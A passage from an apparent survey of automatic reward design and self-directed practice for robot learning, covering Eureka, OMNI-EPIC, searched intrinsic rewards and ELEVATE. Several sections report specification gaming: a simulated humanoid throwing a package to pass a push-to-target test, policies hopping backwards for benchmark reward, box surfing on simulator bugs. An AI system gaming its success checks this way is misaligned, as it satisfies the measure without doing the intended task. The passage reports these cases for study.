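3. GPT-4 chooses sizes, positions and starting states. A drawer must be larger than the book that goes into it, for example, and a door that the robot has to open must start shut.
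4. GPT-4 divides the task into parts and picks a learning method for each. Where the method is reinforcement learning, it also writes the reward function.
5. The robot practises the parts in order, starting each one from the best result of the part before.

Of the 155 generated tasks the researchers inspected, 13 had faulty scenes and 6 had faulty rewards or were wrongly divided into parts. If no task had both kinds of fault, 88% were sound. In one scene, the robot was supposed to load paper into a printer whose tray couldn't move. One reward for folding a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it, because GPT-4 had used the wrong joint angle for "folded".

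On 69 tasks, 77% of training runs produced the intended skill. About two thirds of GPT-4's proposals would lead to a skill in a given run if all 69 tasks were sound to begin with, or about three quarters if the tasks included the usual share of faulty ones. Either share is useful for generating practice, but someone has to find the failures, and the team lists checking learned skills on a large scale as an unsolved problem.

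The robot also had help from a suction cup, which made grasping simpler, and from ready-made programs for approaching and holding objects. On 12 tasks involving objects with moving parts, such as doors, reinforcement learning without those programs failed completely in most cases.

RoboGen picks its starting objects at random, regardless of what the robot has already learned. *OMNI* (2023) argues that a rich world contains infinitely many possible tasks, so some method has to choose among them. Many are learnable but pointless, such as kicking a ball into a goal from a thousand slightly different places. *OMNI* uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, which worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

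*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole environments. A language model proposes a new task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, based on similar tasks that the robot has mastered or failed. It then writes the code for the environment, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five chances to repair it. A separate check compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. The robot then trains on the task, and a success detector checks whether it has completed it. Both successes and failures go into the archive that guides later proposals.

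The OMNI-EPIC experiments used a simple simulated robot that could drive, turn and jump. Unlike POET, OMNI-EPIC writes a new reward for each task. With the same ball and moving target, the robot can practice hitting the target or steering the ball around it, depending on the reward. The variety of skills therefore comes partly from the many rewards, so OMNI-EPIC is weaker evidence than POET that an environment can turn one reward into many skills.

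### Is this reward design by another route?

The researchers chose to put ramps in the hide-and-seek arena, and without them no agent could have learned to use one. A critic can therefore say that the researchers specified ramp use in advance, though less directly than by rewarding it. The food experiment supports this view, since whether the hiders built a large fort depended on the size of a square. Kevin Frans draws a similar lesson from XLand in his notes from a workshop on open-ended learning, that artificial general intelligence has become "a game design problem". A designer who keeps adjusting a game until the right skills appear is doing much the same trial and error as the experts who wrote rewards for Booth and colleagues. Baker and colleagues found, for instance, that the minimum number of long boxes could greatly change how much practice the agents needed.

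One environment can support many skills, whereas rewarding a hundred skills separately would take a hundred reward functions. DeepMind created a pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games, which a program had generated from a short list of parts. The researchers also don't seem to have specified box surfing, since none of them had imagined it.

Their surprise is also a problem for the reply, because a designer who can't foresee the skills can't count on getting useful ones. In another of Baker and colleagues' games, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the team hoped the hiders would build large forts around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and walled them in. This was an excellent strategy, but if the team had needed forts, they would have had to change the game or write another reward.

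The critic is right that people's choices limit what an agent can learn, but the number of choices doesn't have to grow with the number of skills. The work saved depends on how widely an environment can be reused. POET's courses are useful only for walking. A simulated kitchen with working drawers, taps and crockery would take much more effort to build, but a robot could practise hundreds of skills there. People would still have to decide what counts as a good result in that kitchen, such as which drawers should be open.

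### From the simulator to the robot

A seeker that rides a box across the floor has learned to exploit an error in the simulator, a skill that would be worthless on a real robot. Long training makes such errors more likely to matter, since box surfing appeared only after hundreds of millions of games. Designers can fix an error once they notice it, but nobody will watch every strategy in a world with thousands of tasks.

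Household tasks depend on the parts of physics that are hardest to simulate. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for this work, says that simulators must handle contact forces and objects that change shape, and that most of them trade speed for realism. It says its own simulator, Newton, offers both. Speed matters because these methods need so much practice. A simulator that ran ten times slower would turn a month of training into ten months. Vedder nevertheless expects robots to learn in traditional simulators, which calculate the physics, rather than in learned ones.

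The available objects impose another limit. XLand's objects come in four shapes. RoboGen's library is vast, but many of its models look right but don't work properly, like the printer with the fixed tray. RoboGen also struggled to find a stapler and staples that fit together, and a mismatch of a millimetre can make an environment useless for teaching a robot to load a stapler.

Environment design can make policies more robust to such mismatches. In one of Dennis and colleagues' tests, the designing program pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Robots trained against pushes chosen for high regret later handled unfamiliar weights and friction better than robots trained against pushes chosen only to make them fail. But that test and the experiments with POET and RoboGen took place entirely in simulation. Skild did transfer its soccer player to a physical robot, but has not explained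 how it made the transfer work. A ball and a flat pitch are also much easier to simulate than a wet sponge or a drawer full of tangled cables.

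## Can a search find a better reward function than the goal itself?

Most of the experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed wrote their rewards by trial and error, and a computer can automate this process. The computer gives a candidate reward function to a new agent, lets the agent learn from it for a whole lifetime, scores what the agent achieved, and tries the next candidate. The obvious candidate, which rewards the agent for exactly what the score counts, often scores lower than another candidate.

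Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed this kind of search as a model of evolution in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. They define the best reward function as

r* = arg max_{r∈R} 𝔼_{e∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r),e⟩} [F(h)].

Here R is the set of candidates and P is a distribution of environments. An agent A learns from reward r in an environment e drawn from P. This produces a life history h, which the fitness function F scores. The two 𝔼s average the score over environments and over chance events within each life. If agents trained on one reward eat 300, 340 and 320 meals in three environments, that reward scores 320 and beats any reward whose agents average 290.

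The set R of candidate reward functions includes the one that rewards fitness directly, so by definition the best candidate does at least as well as that one. This doesn't show that any candidate does better, and Singh and colleagues ran two experiments to find out.

### Playing with empty boxes

In the first experiment, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four corners contain boxes, so six layouts are possible, and the layout stays the same for the agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat. When it opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step, which is the agent's only chance to eat the food inside. The box then opens fully and the food escapes. At each step, an open box has a 10% chance of closing, and once closed it contains food again. Each meal adds one point of fitness and leaves the agent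 full for one step.

Each candidate reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of where the agent is. The search tested 54,000 candidates and averaged each one's results over 200 sampled environments.

In the harder version of the experiment, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000. No agent can score a point in that time. These were the best rewards:

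| Situation | Best reward of all | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward, a hungry agent loses 0.05 on most steps but only 0.01 when a box is half-open, so opening even an empty box reduces its loss by 0.04. The agent spends the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, which Singh and colleagues compare to play. When food appears, it already knows how to reach and open both boxes. Under the reward based only on eating, the agent loses 0.01 on every step of the first half whatever it does, so it has no lasting reason to visit the boxes.

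The best reward also led agents to a better way of feeding, which was to run between the two boxes. An agent that waits beside one box eats about once every 12 steps, since the box takes ten steps on average to close, and opening it and eating take one step each. If the boxes are six steps apart, an agent that runs between them eats about once every 10 steps, because each box usually closes while the agent is at the other. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. Some other candidate rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

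When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best reward again favoured opening boxes and again beat the best reward based only on eating. The best eating-only reward included a small penalty for hunger. A simpler reward, which gave a positive number for a meal and 0 otherwise, did far worse than the best reward overall. The penalty probably helped because the agent starts with estimates close to zero for every action. When each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries them all. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change how quickly this agent finds a good policy without changing which policy is best.

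The researchers made it possible for the search to discover play by letting the candidate rewards depend on whether the boxes were open. They also chose the 10% closing rate so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. The search found how much to reward opening a box compared with eating, which would have been hard to guess.

### Making up for a learner's limits

If an agent could practise for long enough in an unchanging world, with a suitable learning algorithm, rewarding it for the designer's goal alone would eventually lead it to the best policy. Real agents run out of time or have mistaken assumptions built into them. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore choose the agent's reward separately from the designer's goal to make up for such limits.

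In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, an agent searches for worms in three dead-end corridors and can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent builds a model of its world and plans with it, but the model doesn't include where the agent has recently eaten. In the model, an action the agent has never tried also has no effect.

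With a reward of 1 per worm, this agent ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. After the first agent's first meal, its model predicts that there may be food where it has just eaten, which is the one place the next worm can't be. It has no reason to look in the other corridors, because its model predicts that untried actions lead nowhere.

The search could combine the reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. An action last taken 2 steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken 50 steps ago earns 0.98. The best combination weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. Agents with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average, about 375 times as many as agents rewarded only for eating. Their model was as wrong as before, but the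 reward kept them moving from corridor to corridor.

Potential-based shaping could not have fixed this, because its influence fades as the agent learns, and the worm-eater needs a reason to explore throughout its life. In the boxes experiment, a temporary bonus for opening boxes would have had to last through 10,000 steps without food.

The same reasoning may explain why evolution gave animals so many drives. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants. Since no animal has such an understanding, animals benefit from valuing eating and sex as well.

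If a reward makes up for one learner's weaknesses, a better learner may not need it. An agent that remembered where it had just eaten would benefit less from a reward based mainly on novelty. Designers would then have to repeat the search whenever they improved the learning algorithm, unless the reward also captured something about the world.

### Adjusting the reward by gradient

Trying candidates one by one works only for very simple rewards. A reward made of seven numbers, each with five possible values, has 78,125 candidates, and one made of 20 such numbers has about 95 trillion. A gradient method instead calculates which small changes to the current reward would raise fitness, makes them, and repeats. An early version, in a technical report co-written by Barto (2010), started from a random reward function and found good ones on three small problems, including the boxes problem.

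Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, applied the idea to a reward function in the form of a neural network. The network has a memory, so its reward can depend on everything that has happened in the agent's life so far, including the task rewards. A life consists of many attempts at a task, and each new agent starts with a random policy. Only the reward network carries over from one life to the next. Training works as follows:

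1. The system runs 64 lives at once, each with its own randomly drawn task.
2. Each agent practises and updates its policy five times, using only the reward from the network.
3. The system calculates how small changes to the network would have altered those updates, and through them the agent's later actions.
4. It changes the network in the direction that should raise the total task reward over a lifetime. The agents continue from where they were.

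In symbols, the direction is

∇_η J = 𝔼[G · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · ∇_η θ],

where η stands for the reward network's settings, θ for the policy's settings, and G for the task reward still to come in the agent's life. Reading from right to left, a change in η alters the policy the agent learns, which alters how likely it is to take action a in situation s. G then determines whether the network should have made that action more likely or less. A life can include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace in this way, so the system traces five and uses a value function to estimate the rest of G.

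Zheng and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds:

- **A hidden goal in one of four rooms.** The learned reward drew agents to places they hadn't visited. Once an agent had found the goal, the reward kept sending it back there, whereas two standard curiosity bonuses kept distracting it.
- **Three objects of unknown value.** Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values for each life. The reward led agents to try A and C once each, stick with the better one and avoid B.
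- **Three boxes and a key.** The agent had to fetch the key before it could open a box, but the key earned no task reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward did almost as well as possible.
- **Two objects that swapped values every 250 attempts.** The learned reward turned negative for the currently better object a few attempts before each swap. This made the policy less fixed, so the agent adapted sooner.

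Nobody had told the network to reward novelty or prepare for changes. Singh and colleagues had to give their search a measure of novelty, but this network could compute one from the agent's history. When the team restricted the network's input to the current step, the agents did much worse. With this method, people didn't have to list what the reward could depend on, but they still chose the tasks and wrote the task reward that served as the fitness function.

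### Passing a reward to a new learner

A designer could also pass on what earlier agents learned by copying their policy. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with RL², which trains a policy with memory over many lifetimes and then gives it to the next agent. When nothing else changed, RL² did better. Its agents could already find their way around a grid, while agents with the learned reward started by moving randomly and gradually caught up.

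The team then changed the agents. In one test, they swapped the commands for left and right, and those for up and down. The copied policies did badly because they had learned which command to give in each situation, and the commands now had different effects. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went rather than on which command took it there. It also helped agents with four extra diagonal moves and agents that used Q-learning, a different learning algorithm from the one used in the search. There was no straightforward way to apply the copied policies after either change.

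This is encouraging for robotics, because a reward for opening a drawer still makes sense for a new arm with different joints, while a recording of the old arm's motor commands may be useless. It also eases the worry that a searched reward will suit only one learner. But the learners in these tests differed from each other much less than the worm-eater differs from an agent with a good memory. The rooms, objects and goals also stayed the same, and every new agent still had to learn from scratch.

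### Searching without a score

A person who writes the fitness function has already decided what the agent should achieve. Two other methods avoid a fixed score.

In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, Meier and Mujika (2022) train a series of reward networks, each of which rewards something the agent can almost do. The system runs the latest policy and records the situations it reaches, then takes random actions from there and records the situations that follow. It trains the next reward network to output high numbers for the situations reached by random actions and low numbers for those reached by the latest policy or any earlier one. A new policy then learns from this reward, and the cycle repeats.

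Suppose a robot arm can touch a drawer handle. Random movements from there might pull the drawer out by a centimetre, so the next reward would favour a drawer open by a centimetre. The policy after that might start from one centimetre and reach three. Each reward is easy to earn because the previous policy gets the arm most of the way. But the random movements could equally lead to an odd elbow position, and nothing in the method favours opening the drawer over that.

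Meier and Mujika first tried this in a maze where an agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts to reach the far corner. Their agent reached it after about 40 reward functions. It reused parts of the previous policy and parts of the previous value function, and it often began an attempt by following the previous policy for a while. When they removed any one of these three aids, learning broke down after 19 to 29 reward functions on average.

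In simulation, a half-cheetah learned to do a front flip and a humanoid learned to run and to hop on one leg. After 50 rewards, the humanoid's best running skill matched a policy that had trained on a running reward for 55 million steps on average. The researchers used the running reward only to pick that skill, not to train it. Unlike the label-guessing method DIAYN, the system learned varied speeds even when it received the robot's full set of measurements.

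In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to lose all its lives. Random actions often made it lose a life, and the lower number on the life counter was new, so the next reward favoured it. The method had no outside score to penalise losing lives, and the researchers had to remove the counter from the image. After that, the agent learned over hundreds of rewards to collect a key, open a door and visit four rooms.

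Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, uses survival as the test. A population of simulated creatures looks for food, reproduces and dies. They share one policy, which keeps training throughout. Each creature's reward is a weighted sum of seven terms, for eating, reproducing, pain and changes in four kinds of possession, including coins. The weight for pain is fixed, and the others change when a creature gives birth. For example, if the mother has earned more from eating than her family line would expect at her age, her offspring gets a slightly higher weight for eating, and if she has earned less, it gets a lower one. Bailey calls this method RULE, short for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation.

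The coins were useless, but the first creatures got a reward of 0.3 for each one. Bailey steadily increased the supply until collecting coins left too little time for eating and reproducing. With fixed rewards, every population died out, even when the policy kept learning. Collecting fewer coins would have given the creatures a higher total under those same rewards, since they lost 1 point for dying early, but they didn't discover this in time. Like Singh and colleagues' agents, they couldn't learn the best policy for their reward.

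With RULE, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast increase in coins and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. Mothers who happened to collect many coins passed on a higher weight for coins, but they tended to have fewer offspring. The average coin weight fell from 0.3 to about 0.04 over the generations. When Bailey made the coins nourishing instead, the coin weight rose to the maximum of 1, and the weight for eating ordinary food fell. The creatures also learned to collect nourishing items that were absent from their earlier training, although the weight for those items started close to zero.

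RULE has to work faster than the danger grows. When the coins were strongly poisonous and the supply rose quickly, all 12 populations died out. All 12 also died out when the coins were harmless but the supply rose quickly and the creatures' bodies could evolve too. When the supply rose more slowly, 9 of 12 such populations survived.

Bailey wrote the seven terms, found workable starting weights by trial and error, and trained the first policy by restarting the world whenever all the agents died. RULE can change how much a coin is worth, but it can't add a term that Bailey didn't include. The simulated world also affects which rewards evolve. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), which used another such simulation, reports that too much food stopped rewards from evolving, and that scarcer food led to smaller rewards for movement.

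Survival is also a poor test for a household robot. A population of robots could keep itself charged and repaired for years without doing any housework. To make survival depend on useful work, someone would have to decide which robots to keep, and that decision would be a fitness function.

### A training run for every candidate

A fitness function can be much simpler than a reward function. A family could rate a kitchen robot once a month, without saying how much each movement contributed, and a search could use those ratings to find a reward function that teaches the robot at each step. But each candidate reward function would take a month to test, because its score depends on what a robot learns from it.

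Hafner and colleagues' four-legged robot learned to walk forward in two hours. Testing 54,000 rewards on it, one run each, would take more than 12 years. Simulation makes such searches possible, but they still take a lot of computation. The harder boxes experiment tested 54,000 candidates, each in 200 environments for 20,000 steps per life. That is 216 billion steps, not counting the different learning settings the team tried for each candidate.

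Gradients reduce the waste, since every agent's life helps to improve the reward. Even so, Zheng and colleagues updated their reward network 200,000 times. For the world with three objects of unknown value, their settings imply at least 256 million steps of practice in a room of 25 squares, where an agent lives for at most 500 steps. Meier and Mujika try only one reward at a time but still use most of their computing power to train a new policy for each.

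In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use "weak mitigation" for results showing only that good rewards for limited agents exist. A designer must also ask whether finding such a reward takes less computation than giving the agent more practice on the original goal. For a single robot with a single task, extra practice may well be the better use of a simulator. A search makes more sense if thousands of robots will learn from the result, so it matters that Zheng and colleagues' rewards still worked for new learners.

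A search could also save effort by starting with sensible guesses. The boxes search started without the information that boxes might matter to a hungry agent, so most of its runs tested rewards that a person would have rejected at a glance. Language models can make such guesses, and researchers now use them to propose candidate rewards.

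## Can a language model write reward functions for new robot tasks?

Language models can now write good reward functions for many robot tasks, as long as the task runs in a simulator that can also score the result. A language model has learned from text and code that opening a drawer involves reaching for a handle and pulling it, so a search that uses one may need to try only a few dozen or a few hundred candidates, rather than the 54,000 in the boxes search.

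### How Eureka searches

Many later systems build on the one that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Eureka*. It used the language model GPT-4 and worked in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as "To open the cabinet door", and some general advice on writing rewards. It also receives the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes, which contains the names of the variables a reward can use.
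2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
3. Each program that runs trains a new policy in simulation.
4. A fitness function scores each policy. For the cabinet, an attempt scores 1 if the drawer is more than 39 centimetres open and 0 otherwise.
5. The system sends the best program back to GPT-4, along with its score and a report on how each part of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions.

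A search lasted five rounds, and the team ran five searches for each task, so Eureka could try up to 400 programs per task.

The report on each part of the reward matters because a single score doesn't show which part has failed. In one search, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reward for speed rose from about 1 to over 200 during training, while the reward for staying upright stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 judged that the upright reward had little effect, rescaled both rewards and added a penalty for effort. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Without these reports, Eureka's average score on a set of nine tasks was 28.6% lower.

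### A drawer reward and one revision

The two programs below are illustrations, not Eureka's output. Distances are in metres, and the arm earns the reward at every step.

```python
# Version 1
near   = exp(-10 * distance(hand, handle))
opened = drawer_opening
reward = near + opened
```

A hand resting on the handle earns 1 per step. Pulling the drawer out by a centimetre adds only 0.01, which is about what the arm loses if its hand slips a millimetre off the handle. The arm may therefore learn to rest its hand there and do nothing else. The report would show `near` climbing from 0.05 to 0.98 while `opened` stays close to 0, with the drawer opening in perhaps 3% of attempts. Eureka's instructions tell the model to rescale, rewrite or drop any part that barely changes, so the next version might be:

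```python
# Version 2
near   = exp(-10 * distance(hand, handle))
grip   = 0.5 if handle_between_fingers else 0
opened = 10 * drawer_opening
reward = near + grip + opened
```

Each centimetre the drawer is open now adds 0.1 to the reward. Gripping the handle of a closed drawer earns 1.5 per step, and holding the drawer open at 40 centimetres earns 5.5.

One program that Eureka wrote for this task rewarded the drawer's opening with e^(20 × opening), which is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 when it is open 0.39 metres. The other two parts of the reward could add at most 2 between them, so the robot could never earn as much by hovering as by opening the drawer that far. This reward tended to be high where the expert's reward was low, yet it trained a much better policy.

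### How Eureka compared with experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, a drone and pairs of hands. They report that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks. That figure appears to include ties, because 83% is 24 of 29, the number of tasks on which Eureka matched or beat the experts (all nine in one set and 15 of 20 in the other).

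The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where training on the fitness function alone scores 0 and training on the expert's reward scores 1. The team capped each task's score at 3 so that a few very high scores would not dominate the average. Without the cap, the drawer program above would have scored about 12.

The team used training settings that suited the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. Eureka had a larger advantage because it could test hundreds of programs against the same score that decided the comparison. The result therefore shows that a model plus a large search can beat an expert's finished reward, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 understood the tasks better. Starting Eureka from an expert's reward worked better than either the expert's reward or Eureka alone on every task the team tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at naming the relevant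 variables but less good at combining them.

Eureka also produced a reward that taught a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, which the team says nobody had achieved before. The researchers themselves devised the two stages of training. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained further on a sequence of orientations that made up a spin. A hand that skipped the first stage couldn't complete a single turn.

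### Filling in templates or listening to people

Language to Rewards, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the language model less freedom. The model first uses a template to rewrite the instruction as a description of the desired motion. It then turns the description into settings for reward terms that people have already programmed, such as the height of the torso. A planner repeatedly works out the next movements that would earn the most reward, without training a policy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, points out that this lets the user see the behaviour immediately. The user can then type a correction.

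This is fast, but the robot can pursue only goals that the ready-made terms describe. When Ma and colleagues adapted the method to their tasks, it did about as well as Eureka on simple problems such as balancing a pole but much worse on tasks for robot hands. For pouring from a kettle, it produced a reward for keeping the right objects and hands close together, and the robot succeeded 7% of the time.

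In *Text2Reward*, GPT-4 writes the whole program, as in Eureka, but works from a tidy summary of the simulator prepared by an expert. It can also look at an expert's reward for a similar task. A person watches a video of the trained robot and says what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the program, with no automatic search for a higher score. For example, "lie down" didn't specify which way up a four-legged robot should be, and one comment cleared up the ambiguity. In a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, but only when the first program was fairly good. Without comments, the generated rewards did about as well as experts' rewards or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

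### Getting the policy onto a real robot

A policy can score highly in simulation by overworking its motors or moving in ways that a real robot can't. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a policy trained with one of Eureka's rewards didn't walk at all on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *DrEureka* to deal with this. They first told GPT-4 to write rewards for safe, smooth and stable movement as well as for the task. Safety penalties added afterwards can make the robot overcautious if they are too large.

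The system then tested the trained policy in altered simulations, changing one property at a time. If the robot could still walk with friction between 0.3 and 2, for example, that became the allowed range for friction. GPT-4 chose which properties to vary and how much to vary each one within its range. The system trained new policies under these conditions so that they could work on a real floor.

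On the real Go1, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% further than policies trained with a human-designed reward and settings. In a fixed time, the best policy for a robot hand turned a cube nearly four times as far as the human-designed one. A Go1 also learned to balance on a yoga ball for minutes at a time, though nobody had prepared a reward or a set of conditions for that task. But each final policy had trained under different conditions, so people could not rank them in simulation and had to try them on the robot to find the best.

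### What newer models add

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-5 in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. On 12 simulated tabletop tasks, policies trained with Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the benchmark's hand-written rewards and 17% for a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On four harder humanoid tasks, Eureka's rewards did far better than the hand-written ones, which led to success only 8% of the time.

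One humanoid task was to walk up to a package and push it to a target. Eureka's humanoid threw the package there instead, which passed the success test but didn't follow the instruction. Lee and colleagues' system reduced this kind of behaviour by having a model check videos of the policy trained with each candidate reward function and suggest changes to the reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) compared six published reward-design methods on 21 simulated tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write every reward. Most methods trained 40 policies per search. The methods performed surprisingly alike. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward, instead of the last version. A simple combination of such choices beat all six methods.

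The team also tested whether revision improves the reward functions. With 16 candidates in total, the model did about as well on seven of ten tasks when it wrote them all at once as when it revised them in stages. Revision helped with opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object, which were among the harder tasks. The later rounds seem mostly to adjust the weights in a reward whose structure the model chose at the start.

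### Learning an ability the robot lacks

In all these systems, a person chooses which skill the robot should learn. *ELEVATE* (Liu, Corcodel and Zhao, 2026) instead uses repeated failures to determine the skill. Its robot is a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The robot starts with one learned policy for walking and moving the arm. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 writes programs that use this policy to carry out tasks.

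One task required the robot to reach within 5 centimetres of a point 1.25 metres above the floor. The agent's first program left the hand 22 to 24 centimetres too low. Two revisions also failed from all 15 starting positions, and the better one was about 20 centimetres short. Because quite different programs had failed in the same way, the agent concluded that the robot needed a new physical ability. It proposed two policies, one for rearing up with the front feet against the wall and one for using the arm from that position.

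The agent then wrote and revised the rewards. At first, the robot sat back on its hind legs, which tilted its body upwards but lowered its shoulders. The agent changed the reward so that tilting counted only in combination with shoulder height, and strengthened a simulated upward force that helped the robot during early training. It later removed the force, and the robot learned to rear up unaided.

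Getting down required a third policy. Its first reward, based on a normal standing pose, led the robot to hold its body level at the right height with its front feet still pressed against the wall. The agent added a penalty for feet on the wall and a reward for feet on the floor, and after further changes the robot learned to stand normally.

The agent acquired these three abilities in each of five independent runs. Success on the high-reaching task rose from 0 of 50 attempts to 50 of 50, and the agent reused the policies in later tasks without further training. After training only in simulation, the physical robot fetched an object from a high rack in 18 of 20 attempts and placed one there in 16 of 20. A run took 20 to 22 hours, including 4 to 6 hours of policy training on one graphics processor, and cost about $250 to $340 in language-model use.

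The comparison systems scored zero on the five tasks that required a new ability, but this was inevitable because they couldn't train new policies and the researchers had put the targets out of reach. Liu and colleagues also gave the agent substantial help by supplying two training templates, one for moving into a new posture and holding it, and one for using the arm from a supported posture. The first two policies the agent proposed match these templates exactly. It still had to work out that the wall could serve as a support, and when the researchers put a box in the room, it trained the robot to stand with its front feet on the box instead, without being told to.

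### What people still supply

ELEVATE's agent chose which abilities to train, but the researchers wrote the success tests and chose the seven tasks that exposed the need for those abilities. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes a similar point about Eureka, whose reports depend on an existing fitness function. The language model turns a test of success into a reward that a robot can learn from. This is often hard even when the test is obvious. In *Hyperagents* (2026), for example, a simulated four-legged robot had to raise its torso as high as possible. A direct reward for height taught it to stand tall, although jumping would have raised its torso higher.

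A search also inherits any fault in the score it relies on. Bhamidipaty and colleagues used existing benchmarks to score a simulated humanoid's walking and crawling. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. A simple script that made the humanoid hop along facing backwards earned a similar score, so the benchmark was at fault as well as the generated rewards. In another task, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

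People can correct some of this by describing what they see. When Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic reports with a person's comments, the humanoid ran about a quarter slower, but 15 of 20 people preferred the way it moved. However, commenting on each skill takes up human time that automation was supposed to save.

Each candidate reward function also needs its own training run. Lee and colleagues' tabletop searches used 20 candidates with 50 million steps each, or a billion steps per search. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' humanoid searches averaged about 24 hours each on a high-end graphics processor. If a real robot needed two hours of practice per candidate, a search with 40 candidates would take 80 hours for a single skill. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids policy training by having a model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt, though the paper predicts worse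 results on tasks that benefit from extensive practice.

### A kitchen has no variable for an open drawer

Eureka's reward program for the drawer task reads the exact positions of the handle and both fingertips, and gets how far the drawer is open from the fourth joint of a simulated cabinet. The simulator already calculates these numbers to move the objects, so the reward program gets them without error or extra work. An ordinary kitchen drawer has no sensor in its runners, so a real robot has to rely on its cameras, and its hand may hide the handle just as the robot grasps it.

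In Eureka's program, overestimating a drawer's opening by 3.5 centimetres doubles the main part of the reward. A policy trained on such estimates might learn to put the robot's arm where it makes the camera-based estimate too high. Someone could fit a sensor to every drawer, but the robot would also need to detect whether a pan is clean, a lid is tight or a glass is cracked.

Training in simulation avoids part of the problem because a finished policy doesn't need its reward. Text2Reward's real arm used an image-segmentation model and a depth camera to estimate where the blocks were, but only so that the policy could act. ELEVATE's robot likewise used its cameras to find the bottle, and never had to calculate the rewards for shoulder height or feet on the wall. But such a robot can't use the same rewards to keep learning after it leaves the simulator. If a real drawer sticks and the policy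 fails, the reward program used to train the policy can't detect the failure. To keep practising, the robot needs either a simulation of that particular drawer or a way to judge the result from its camera images.

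## Can a robot set its own tasks and learn from them?

Robots can already choose some of their own practice tasks and improve by attempting them, though mostly in simulation and always within limits that people set. ELEVATE's agent came close to this by deciding which new abilities to train, but only after it failed at tasks the researchers had chosen. In other systems, the robot starts choosing tasks before anyone has assigned it one.

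### Choosing goals of the right difficulty

When a robot picks its own target for how far to open a drawer, each target defines a new reward function. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) use this kind of reward in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The robot receives 1 if it gets close enough to its goal and 0 otherwise. Each attempt ends when the robot reaches the goal, so the average total reward equals the robot's chance of success.

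The robot still has to choose a goal, and most goals teach it little. Suppose an arm opens the drawer to 5 centimetres in 95% of attempts, to 12 centimetres in 40%, and never to 35. Its attempts at 35 all earn 0 and its attempts at 5 nearly all earn 1, so neither goal shows it much about which movements work better. Florensa and colleagues train a robot on goals it currently reaches between 10% and 90% of the time, which in this example means 12 centimetres. Once the arm has mastered that, it may be able to reach 20 centimetres some of the time.

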